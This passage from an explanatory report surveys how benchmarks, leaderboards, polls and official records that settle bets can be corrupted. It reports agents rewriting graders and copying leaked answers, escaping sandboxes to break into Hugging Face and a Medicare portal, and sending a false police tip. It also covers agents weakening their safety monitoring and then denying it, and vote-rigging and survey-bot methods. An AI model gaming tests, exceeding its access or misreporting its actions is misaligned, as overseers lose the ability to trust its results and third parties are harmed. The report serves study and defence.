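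The exploit worked to some extent on all ten benchmarks and produced near-perfect scores on nine. On the tenth, AgentBench, it succeeded on fewer than 90% of the tasks because they vary so much. Wang, Li and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks where it was a main way in |
|---|---|---|
| Poor separation | The agent and the grader share a workspace, so the agent can change what the grader uses | 4 |
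| Answers within reach | The agent can read or download the correct answers | 2 |
| Unsafe handling of submissions | The grader runs material from the agent as part of its own program | 2 |
| Hidden instructions | Text in an answer sways the AI model that marks it | 0 |
| Loose matching | An answer earns credit for containing expected words | 1 |
| Gaps in the marking rules | Something easier than the task earns full marks | 1 |
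| Misplaced trust | The grader accepts test results that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers it does not need, such as unrestricted internet access | 0 |

(The last column adds up to more than ten because some benchmarks had two main flaws.)

SWE-bench Verified tests agents on 500 real software bugs. An agent passes a task if its fix makes the software pass a series of tests. But those tests run in a workspace that the agent's submission can alter, and the grader accepts whatever results they produce. BenchJack could make nearly every test appear to pass without fixing any bugs.

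None of the ten benchmarks was compromised mainly through hidden instructions. This is weak evidence that AI graders can resist such instructions, because the paper lists an AI judge as part of the grading for only one benchmark, WebArena.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws. This count is less reliable than the scores because it depends on an AI agent's reading of the code, whereas running an exploit proves that it works. The count also includes flaws that are harmless alone. For example, internet access may not help an agent cheat if nothing useful is online. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, so one flaw that affects every task could matter more than dozens that each affect a single task.

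### Repairs that held and repairs that failed

Wang, Li and colleagues then had a coding agent repair each benchmark and ran BenchJack again. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half in only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, were among those that remained highly exploitable.

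The difference came from how the benchmarks were built. If the agent and the grader run in the same environment, a repair can block one way of interfering with the grader but leaves the shared access that made it possible. Removing that access requires redesigning the benchmark.

The four benchmarks that responded best were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds of attack and repair, the share of exploitable tasks on each fell from nearly all to under 10%, and it reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld. This shows only that BenchJack found no more exploits on those two, though the paper calls them "unhackable". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, powered both the attacker and the repairer, so a different attacker might find exploits that both missed. The other benchmarks would probably do worse, because these four were chosen for their sounder design.

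BenchJack is public, so a company that wants an inflated score can use it as easily as a benchmark's owner can. A near-perfect score would look suspicious, but a company that cheated on a tenth of the tasks would be much harder to catch.

### What models do without being asked

BenchJack could study the grader's code in advance, and its only goal was a high score, whereas a model in an ordinary test is instructed to do the task. BenchJack's scores therefore measure how far someone could cheat, but not how much cheating has inflated published results.

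Some benchmark results are known to have been inflated. The developers of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. According to Wang, Li and colleagues, the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fixes from the projects' stored history. Counting all of these answers as failures would lower the score to about 61%, although the model might have solved some of those problems without copying.

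In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how often agents interfere with a grader they can edit. They asked agents to improve small machine-learning models that predict credit risk, recognise images or judge the tone of a sentence. Each agent worked in a folder that also held the scoring program. The instructions said nothing about tampering, but in half the runs the agent tried to change the scoring program or the score it reported. No agent cheated by training on the test data.

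The 50% rate is a poor guide to current systems because the two language models, TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, were small and already old in 2026. Any change to the main scoring program also counted as an attempt, whatever the reason. Both models had the same rate, and the runs were split equally between two versions of the agent, so one version may have edited the program every time and the other never.

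The evidence for the remedy is stronger. When Atinafu and Cohen computed the score with a clean copy of the program that the agent could not reach, tampering no longer affected the result in any run. This made the typical run 25% to 31% longer, but added only about 2% in control runs where the agent changed nothing. In a separate test with scripted attacks, they had to both lock the grader and block access to the test data to stop every attack. With only the grader locked, a script could still train on the test data, and with only the data blocked, it could still rewrite the grader.

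More recent models also try to cheat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills by hiding a string of characters in a simulated computer system and setting rules for how a model may find it. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model in its analysis sometimes broke those rules without being prompted to. Rates for the five models ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to a report by 茄子 (2026) for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. Models searched the web for solutions, attacked systems outside the test and probed the grading software for the answer. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert.

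These rates are minimums, because AISI detected the cheating with an AI monitor that may have missed some. Asking the models was even less reliable, because they did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI's staff also read the records of test runs before publishing capability results, and AISI says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheat has inflated those results. This review takes time, and AISI expects to have less of it if companies release models faster.

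Some models cheat far more often than others in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It tests 20 models in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks and counts the runs in which the agent cheated. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports Gray Swan's figures for other models, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

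Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers much more than tampering with a grader. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Deleting the file was bad conduct, but it would not make a benchmark score misleading in the way that a rewritten grader would. The range in cheating among Google's models still supports AISI's view that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains a model. AISI had found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less.

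Both AISI and Gray Swan have to decide which actions count as cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) makes this easier by planting shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks, so that a program can detect when a model takes one. The method is reliable for the planted shortcuts but cannot count any the designers overlooked.

Agents that work together can also learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. The instructions said that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did the same. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", so catching a cheat does little to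 stop it from spreading if other agents can still read it. The effect carried over to a new task with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

In July 2026, an OpenAI model under test escaped its restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*).

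### Answers on the open web

Benchmark answers are often already public. Exam-preparation sites, forums and data archives copy benchmark questions, and an agent that searches the web may open one of those pages. This is called search-time contamination. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured it on six medical benchmarks with 6,803 questions. The paper mainly studied Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches and reasoning outsiders can inspect.

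The June 2026 study distinguishes three levels of contamination and uses a different method to detect each:

- **A benchmark page in the search results.** The agent has not opened the page, but its address suggests that it hosts test questions. A program looks for telltale words and site names in the address.
- **A page with the question.** The agent opens a page that contains the wording of the question but not the answer. A program measures the longest passage that the page and the question share.
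- **A page with the question and the answer.** An AI model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges whether the correct answer appears alongside the exact question.

People checked the AI model's judgements on two of the benchmarks. On MedQA, they agreed with about 95% of the leaks it reported. On a sample from Medbullets, they agreed with every leak it reported but found that it had missed about one in six leaks.

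The table shows how often the agent found an answer online. The last two columns combine the study's results for smaller groups of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found online | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24%) | 95% | 85% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (8%) | 98% | 94% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3%) | 89% | 76% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (3%) | 97% | 91% |
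| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 3 (2%) | 100% | 23% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (1%) | 74% | 40% |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure appears to come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The agent scored 24.8% on all 149 questions but 20.8% on the 77 that showed no sign of contamination. However, it found the answers to only three questions, and excluding those lowers its score by 1.5 percentage points, to 23.3%.

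The rest of the gap comes mainly from questions with the mildest contamination, and the method for detecting it was very broad. A web address containing a word as common as "test" or "question" could count as contamination, so a page about blood tests might be flagged. The clean group had only 77 questions, so a 4-point difference could also be due to chance.

MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance exams, provides better evidence because the agent found 507 answers. Including those questions raises the agent's score by about 2.5 points. This is only an estimate of the inflation, since questions that many websites have copied may be easier or harder than the others.

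The agent's behaviour shows more directly that it used the answers. Its tentative answers on MedMCQA were right 19% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 79% just after. (The study counted having no tentative answer as wrong, so part of this jump may come from the agent committing itself to an answer for the first time.)

Finding an answer does not always change a score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without it, so the leaks could have added very little.

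Valyu, an agent that seems to search a more selective set of sources, found no leaked answers to the same 100 questions. But it found many for PubMedQA, a benchmark built from a medical research database that Valyu searches. The paper gives the rate as both 78% and 65%. Restricting the search therefore helps only if the benchmark's questions come from outside the sources being searched.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents, publishing the agents' searches and restricting access to test questions. A closed collection makes comparisons fairer, but the benchmark then no longer tests how well an agent copes with the live web. They also acknowledge that someone could publish a benchmark's answers to distort the scores.

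Blocking leaked pages is not enough if a model has already learned the answers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested models without web access on BrowseComp, a benchmark meant to test web searching, and gave them four attempts at each question. The best model answered 44.5% of the questions correctly at least once. The paper notes that this does not prove the models had seen the benchmark, since general knowledge can also be enough to guess an answer.

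The paper's remedy is 335 new questions that depend on little-known facts published in the previous 90 days. Every model answered fewer than 2% of them from memory. With web search, the models scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both. The new questions will get easier as models train on later material, so someone will have to keep replacing them. Forecasting benchmarks avoid this by asking about events that haven't happened yet, but their scores depend on someone recording the outcomes correctly.

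### Leaderboards that depend on public votes

Chatbot Arena, a popular website for comparing AI models, has no answer key to leak. A user asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings like those of chess players. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the share of votes that A should win against B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

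A ten-point lead means model A should win 51.4% of the votes. When two models are this close, a small number of dishonest votes can reverse their order.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found, in simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, that an attacker could improve a model's rank with only a few hundred new votes. The site had more than 190 models at the time, so any given model appeared in only about 1% of the pairings, and an attacker who voted only in those would make slow progress. The simulated attacker also voted on pairings of other models, which changes those models' ratings and can therefore change the favoured model's rank.

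The site hides the models' names to prevent this kind of favouritism, but a user may still recognise which model wrote an answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) demonstrated this and concluded that such leaderboards are potentially vulnerable if they lack bot protection and other defences. In a note printed in the paper, Chatbot Arena replied that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard and pointed out that the experiments were simulations that had not affected the real rankings. The reply is only partly reassuring, because a dishonest vote can look exactly like a sincere preference.

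The same paper's lay summary says that preventing the attack is feasible and that the researchers were working with the Chatbot Arena team. The vote-rigging study tested several defences of its own but called for more work. Neither study measured how well the site's later defences would stop someone with money to gain.

AI companies have an interest in their own rankings, but outsiders can profit from them too, because Polymarket takes bets on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* reproduces the rules of one such contract. The contract pays out on the company in first place when the resolver checks the leaderboard. If companies are still tied after the earlier tiebreakers, the one whose name comes first alphabetically wins. If the site is offline, the market stays open until it returns and then settles on the first check.

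A trader could therefore vote on the leaderboard that decides their own bet. UMA's token holders can also vote on bets they hold, but their tokens might lose value after a scandal, while Chatbot Arena voters have no such stake. Even if the vote were rigged, a resolver would have no error to correct, because the contract depends on which company ranks first, and the company that benefited would actually be in first place.

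The contract depends on the ranking at one moment, just as Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin bets once depended on the price at one moment. An attacker would need to keep a company in first place only until the resolver checked. Using its average position over several weeks would make this harder. Because only first place matters, a few hundred votes may not be enough to change the outcome when the leader is well ahead. The danger is greatest when two companies are almost level shortly before the deadline. Shares in either might then cost around 50 cents, so an attacker who could decide the order would roughly double their money.

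## What can AI agents do to official records and automated audits?

Many official records, like public leaderboards, accept submissions from people nobody has vetted. Police forces accept anonymous tips, pollsters rely on answers typed into web forms, and companies reimburse expenses based on photographed receipts. An AI agent that can use a web browser can submit all three. The most capable agents can also break into computers, which might let them change records that the public can only read.

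### A false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller AI models, sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It used the form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information from the public. Anthropic disclosed the incident that October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which its models had acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended.

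Claude was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting a form. The article also quotes part of the tip, in which Claude said it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description of the killer. Claude left the name and contact fields blank.

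The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The police had not known about the tip and called the delay "unacceptable".

One discarded tip is weak evidence of how well such filters work. Nobody has explained why the site treated this one as spam, and a vague message with no contact details is easy to dismiss. Anthropic believes that Claude was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. That seems right, since the model had nothing to gain. But a detective reading the tip could not have known the motive. Someone who wanted false entries in a public database could also ask an agent to write thousands of them.

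Whether those entries affected a forecast would depend on what the agency published. Suppose forecasters were asked how many complaints a regulator would receive in March. If the regulator counted every form submitted, a few hundred invented complaints could decide the answer. If it counted only complaints that its staff had screened, the attacker would have to fool the staff as well.

### AI respondents in opinion polls

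Opinion polls are more exposed than tip lines, because every accepted answer counts towards the published figure. Westwood, a professor of government at Dartmouth College, tested how well pollsters could keep AI out by building an AI agent that takes online surveys while posing as a person (*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, 2025). Each fake respondent had an invented background. The agent kept track of its earlier answers so that later ones were consistent, and it wrote more simply when posing as someone with less education.

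Researchers normally catch careless or automated respondents with attention checks, such as an instruction to pick a particular answer. The agent passed 99.8% of these in 6,000 trials. It also got past logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleth" questions, which ask for something that a machine can do easily and most people can't.

In the most quoted result, adding between 10 and 52 fake responses to each of seven national polls taken before the 2024 US presidential election would have changed which candidate was ahead, according to Euronews' *AI poses ‘existential threat’ to polling, mimicking human responses almost perfectly* (2025). At about five cents each, 52 responses would cost about $2.60. Survey panels usually pay people to take part, so the attacker might make a profit.

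These numbers are small mostly because the polls were close. In a poll of 1,500 people, a two-point lead is 30 respondents, so adding 31 supporters of the other candidate would reverse it, whether they were AI agents or paid humans. Sampling error alone could move that lead by about five points either way, so a careful reader would already have treated the race as a tie.

A tiny shift in a poll can be valuable to someone who has bet on the result, though. Suppose a contract pays out if at least 45% of people approve of a governor in a named poll, and 448 of the 1,000 genuine respondents do. Four fake respondents who say they approve would raise the figure from 44.8% to just over 45%. An attacker wouldn't know the running total and would have to add more to be safe. Raising a figure of 45% by three points would take about 58 fakes among 1,000 genuine respondents. The fakes would also have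 to get into that particular survey, and the pollster's weighting for age, region or past vote might shrink or magnify their effect.

Westwood measured what an AI agent can do, not how many respondents in real surveys are AI agents. Replies have focused on that difference. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that AI may pose challenges for surveys, but argue that Westwood and two follow-up papers overstate their case and conflate distinct risks. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's study, rejected their letter in May 2026. One of the letter's signatories works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants, and another used to advise the company.

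Prolific's staff also took part in a later study, which found that AI chatbots had not yet infiltrated online survey data. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that two of the study's authors are Prolific employees and a third is a past adviser. Natalia Pinzón, who studies survey data integrity and had no part in the work, called it "rigorous", so the conflict of interest is a reason for caution more than dismissal. In its response to Westwood, *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025), the survey company Verasight also argues that solutions exist, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

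People already corrupt online surveys without AI. The researcher Leib Litman found a worldwide trade in access to paid surveys, including Facebook posts selling the ID numbers of approved workers. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Litman says that apparent bots are often people abroad who speak little English.

Someone who clicks through a survey for money has no reason to favour one candidate, so their answers mostly add noise. An attacker who has bet on the poll would want every fake respondent to lean the same way. Evidence suggests that AI respondents are still rare across surveys in general, but a few dozen in one poll worth manipulating would hardly change an industry-wide estimate.

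### Getting into the systems that hold the data

Most resolution sources don't accept submissions from the public. To change a weather reading or an official statistic, an attacker needs the same access as the agency's staff. Whoever edited the Myrnohrad map needed this kind of access too. An AI agent that can break into the agency's computers might get it without an insider.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed public and non-public files, as Coker reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026). OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government until September. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, describes officials as furious about the wait. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports delays within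 the government as well. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

A forecasting question might name a record like this portal as its source, such as one about how many people will consult a doctor by video next quarter. In the known breach, the agent read files, and no public evidence shows that it altered a figure or intended to. Several of the cases Anthropic disclosed in October were similar. Claude Mythos 5 got around restrictions to reach data behind a local government's property map, and queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, went further and ran commands on a university's server while trying to finish a scientific analysis. Someone who can run commands on a server can often change files there too.

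Someone could profit from reading an official record early, without altering it. A trader who saw a statistic the day before its release could bet on the correct answer. The market would still resolve correctly, but the other traders would lose money to someone with inside information.

These incidents were accidental, so they don't show what an agent could do if told to break in. The UK AI Security Institute tested that on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, its hardest to date. Security specialists had reviewed the design, and the network had "no intentionally planted route to compromise", according to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The agent therefore had to find a real weakness, whereas many hacking exercises contain one planted by the designers.

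OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network without human help in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. Its quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

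Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. All 12 runs also used the same network, so they are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably beat that network, but they don't show how many others it could beat.

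Still, the results are worrying for small organisations whose data decide bets. A think tank or a regional water agency may well have weaker computer security than a network built to be hard to attack, and may have nobody on duty at night. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

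After getting in, an intruder who wanted to win the Northbridge bet would need to find the table of river levels, change the right figure and keep the change in place until the bet settled. The last step may be the easiest, since the Myrnohrad bet paid out on a false advance that was gone by the next morning. A single change could also affect many questions if several platforms and benchmarks used the same database.

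Cheaper hacking lowers the cost of corrupting a source but barely changes the expected penalty. An attack with a 20% chance of success, $5,000 in costs and an expected penalty of $5,000 pays only if the attacker stands to gain more than $50,000. Cutting the costs to $168 lowers that threshold to about $26,000, and even a free attack would need a gain of more than $25,000. Breaking into a government agency is plainly a crime, unlike Eisenberg's trades, so as hacking gets cheaper, deterrence depends more on the attacker's chance of getting caught.

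Neither the Medicare breach nor the Zero Energy test was an attempt to change an outcome. In the Medicare breach, the agent went beyond what OpenAI had meant it to do, while the agent in the Zero Energy test did what its testers asked. An agent can also exceed its limits during an authorised test. In an earlier test by the same institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as it did for all its hacking tests at the time. An agent told to make money on a prediction market might also go further than its owner meant, though there is no public record of one tampering with a source to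 make money this way.

### Fabricated evidence for automated audits

An audit usually starts with documents from the people being audited. Image generators can now produce a convincing crumpled receipt, and language models can write a matching invoice or email trail. AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims, said that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it identified in September 2025, up from none a year earlier.

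That figure is the share of AI-made fakes among the fakes that AppZen caught. It is not a detection rate, because it leaves out the fakes that got through. Companies that sell such software know how many fakes they have stopped, but neither they nor their customers can count the ones that nobody noticed. To measure a checker properly, someone has to mix known fakes with genuine documents and count both the fakes it misses and the genuine documents it flags.

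The false alarms matter because most documents are genuine. Suppose a checker did as well on 10,000 invoices, of which 100 were fake, as Zhang and Stadie's models did on single news passages, flagging 98% of the fakes but also 46% of the genuine ones:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fake invoices | 98 | 2 |
| 9,900 genuine invoices | 4,554 | 5,346 |

Only about one flagged invoice in 47 would be fake. Staff could not investigate thousands of innocent suppliers, so the company would probably make the checker less strict and let more fakes through. Invoices may be easier to judge than news, because a company can compare them with its own orders and payments. The example only shows why a catch rate should not be quoted without the rate of false alarms.

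Logs pose a different problem when the system under audit can write to them. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes simulated case studies in which AI agents undermined the checks on their work. In one, an agent altered records, and in others an agent hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Mislabelling is harder for an automated audit to handle, because the log can be complete and accurate while the AI model reading it reports a false verdict. Anthropic built these cases to make abstract risks concrete, so they show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that, outside simulations, its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring in two cases, and that one of them then falsely denied it.

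An automated audit can also fail when no record has been falsified. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic searched its logs for hacking tests in which Claude had reached the real internet. The models had been told they were working in a closed simulation, but a configuration error had left it connected. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems. To save time, Anthropic used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff came across the missed transcripts in August while preparing material for METR, which evaluates AI systems. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

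Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding all four known cases is encouraging, but four cases make a very small test. A review that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The known cases may also have been easier to find than unknown ones, because Anthropic's staff had already seen what they looked like. Nobody had tampered with these transcripts or tried to hide anything in them. The first search failed because it didn't cover the right files, so a better reader of transcripts would have failed too.

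### Has AI corrupted a resolution source?

As of early December 2026, no public case shows an AI system deliberately corrupting the source that settles a bet or a forecast. People changed the war map and, it seems, the thermometer reading, with no known help from AI. But each part of such an attack has happened separately. Claude put a false statement into a police database, and an OpenAI agent got into a government statistics portal. The incident closest to a deliberate attack was the break-in at Hugging Face, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) attributes to a combination of OpenAI models including GPT-5.6 Sol. Those models are not known to have changed the benchmark answers they were after.

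Victims do not always notice these incidents, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has happened. Philadelphia's police learned of the false tip from Anthropic, and Anthropic found the January incident seven months later by searching its own transcripts. If a criminal ran a copy of a model on private computers, no AI company would have transcripts to search, and the organisation that kept the record would have to discover the attack itself.

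Traders who lose money have a reason to examine the records that settle their bets, which is an advantage those records have over a police tip line. In Paris, though, the scrutiny came too late to stop the payouts.

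## What makes a resolution source harder to corrupt?

The Paris temperature bets depended on a single thermometer, so one false reading could decide them. If they had used the median reading from three weather stations, the two spikes would probably not have affected the outcome. Extra sources help less if they can fail together.

### Several sources

Suppose a contract follows the majority of three sources, and each has a 5% chance of giving a false answer. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least two are false is

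3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or 0.725%, about a seventh of the risk with one source. But sources that look separate often get their information from the same place. If all three also rely on a data feed that is wrong 2% of the time, the risk becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725 ≈ 0.027,

or about 2.7%. Most of that risk comes from the shared feed, and no number of extra sources that rely on it can bring the total below 2%. Three news sites that all quote the Northbridge water agency, for example, amount to one river gauge.

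These figures apply when sources are corrupted by chance, but an attacker would pick the weakest ones. If the three sources would cost $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 to corrupt, an attacker could produce a false majority for $11,000 by corrupting the two cheapest. A majority of the three is therefore much harder to corrupt than the $1,000 source alone, but much easier than the $100,000 source alone.

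Requiring all three sources to agree would raise the cost of a false answer to $111,000, but anyone could then block a true answer for $1,000. The sources would also disagree about 14% of the time even without an attacker. Naming a backup source, as the Myrnohrad rules did, also creates an opening for attackers, who can try to take the main source offline if the backup is easier to corrupt.

Orisi, an early system for bringing outside data to Bitcoin, used several reporters so that no single reporter could falsify an answer. Caldarelli explains that this didn't solve the problem, because the reporters could collude and one person could pose as several anonymous reporters. AI makes it easier to create reporters that only appear to be separate. Chen and colleagues argue that agreement among copies of one AI agent should count as one source, and they have the same concern about different agents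 built on a shared model.

### Waiting periods and corrections

Extra sources help only if someone compares them before the payout. Polymarket's usual two-hour challenge period leaves little time for that, and a dispute may not add much more. Nechepurenko found that after a first dispute reopened a question, the median time to the next proposal was between 5 and 48 minutes, depending on the contract version. If nobody disputed that proposal during another two-hour period, a market with a median delay would settle within three hours of the first dispute. The Institute for the Study of War took at least a day to confirm that the advance on its map was unauthorised.

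Waiting longer to settle a market after the source publishes its answer costs traders fairly little. If a market holds $1 million and interest rates are 4%, locking up the money for an extra week costs them about $770 in total. The right wait depends on how quickly errors in the source usually come to light. Polymarket's blockchain records can't be used to measure the current wait because, as Nechepurenko points out, they include the times of proposals and disputes but not the time the source published its answer.

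Polymarket's contracts also accept "too early" as an answer, which reopens the question without paying anyone. A resolver who sees that a map is still changing could give that answer to delay settlement.

Saved copies of a source make the waiting period more useful. Hourly copies stored by someone unconnected with the bet would show when a figure changed, even if the publisher later restored the original, though they would not show which version was true.

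The rules also need to specify which corrections count. A benchmark can recalculate its scores years later, but a platform can't easily recover money that traders have withdrawn. Nechepurenko cites international principles for financial systems, under which the rules should identify when a payment becomes final. A betting contract could do this by accepting corrections for only seven days.

A fixed deadline still gives losing traders a week to pressure the publisher, as traders pressured Emanuel Fabian. Requiring a public correction notice with a stated reason would make a quiet change to one sentence useless to them, but it would not help if the publisher gave in and invented a reason.

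### Proof of where data came from

An attacker can show the resolver a forged copy of the source instead of changing the source itself. Publishers can guard against this with a digital signature, which is a code they produce for each file using a secret key. Anyone can check the code with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one character of the file has changed.

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) signs the academic records it places on the Bitcoin blockchain. As Caldarelli explains, anyone can upload a fake MIT certificate, but they can't give it MIT's signature. Signatures would also provide the proof of origin that Lu and Zhang's list of trusted publishers lacked.

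Getting data directly from its publisher requires the publisher's cooperation. API3, a blockchain data project, offers software that lets organisations supply their own data directly to contracts, but Caldarelli notes that it can't oblige anyone to take part. The Institute for the Study of War objects to bets on its maps, so it would be unlikely to volunteer.

Other systems can prove what a website sent without the site owner's cooperation. Caldarelli describes Oraclize, an early service that fetched data and attached a cryptographic proof that it had not altered the data. It used a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to tamper with. Users of such systems have to trust the hardware and a process that is hard to inspect. Oraclize's users also depended on one company to deliver the data.

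Similarly, photographs and videos can carry content credentials, which are signed records of the device or software that produced the file and any later edits. Credentials on the genuine videos of Benjamin Netanyahu might have made them harder to dismiss as AI-generated. But a missing credential proves little, because many cameras don't add them and screenshots don't preserve them. Someone could also photograph a forged document with a camera that adds credentials, and the photograph's credentials would be valid.

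None of these methods shows that the original data were true. At Charles de Gaulle, a signed feed would have delivered the false 21.9°C with a valid signature. A researcher with permission to update a war map could publish a false advance that passed every check, and a hacker who reached the signing computer might do the same. Provenance protects data after publication, but it doesn't protect the instruments or the people who run them.

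### Checks on the instruments

To catch a false temperature reading, someone has to compare it with other evidence about the weather. In Paris, the plunge in humidity and the normal readings at nearby stations pointed to tampering, but nobody had to check them before the payout.

An odd reading can be accurate. Caldarelli makes this point about prices, and it also applies to the weather. A dying thunderstorm can produce a heat burst, a downward current of hot, dry air that raises the temperature by several degrees within minutes, even at night. Humidity falls too, so a reviewer would also need wind records and readings from nearby stations to judge whether the reading was real.

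False alarms are acceptable here because they are rare and only delay a payout. Suppose a station naturally reads 3°C above all its neighbours on one day in 500, and someone tampers with it on one day in 10,000. Over 10,000 days, a check for such gaps would flag about 20 natural readings and one attack, so a person would have to review roughly one case every 16 months.

Discarding flagged readings automatically would create a new way to cheat. On a hot day, a trader who had bet against the heat could warm the sensor further to get its reading thrown out.

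The main way around these checks is to make a smaller change. A check that tolerates gaps of 2°C will miss a half-degree rise, but such a rise can decide a bet only when the temperature is already close to the threshold. Other traders can see how close it is, so the winning shares might cost 40 cents instead of half a cent. At that price, the Paris trader who made $21,398 from a $119 stake would have needed to stake about $14,000 to make as much.

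A second thermometer in the same enclosure would reveal a broken sensor, but anyone who could heat one could probably heat both. A thermometer several kilometres away protects better against tampering, although it measures slightly different weather.

### Resolvers without bets

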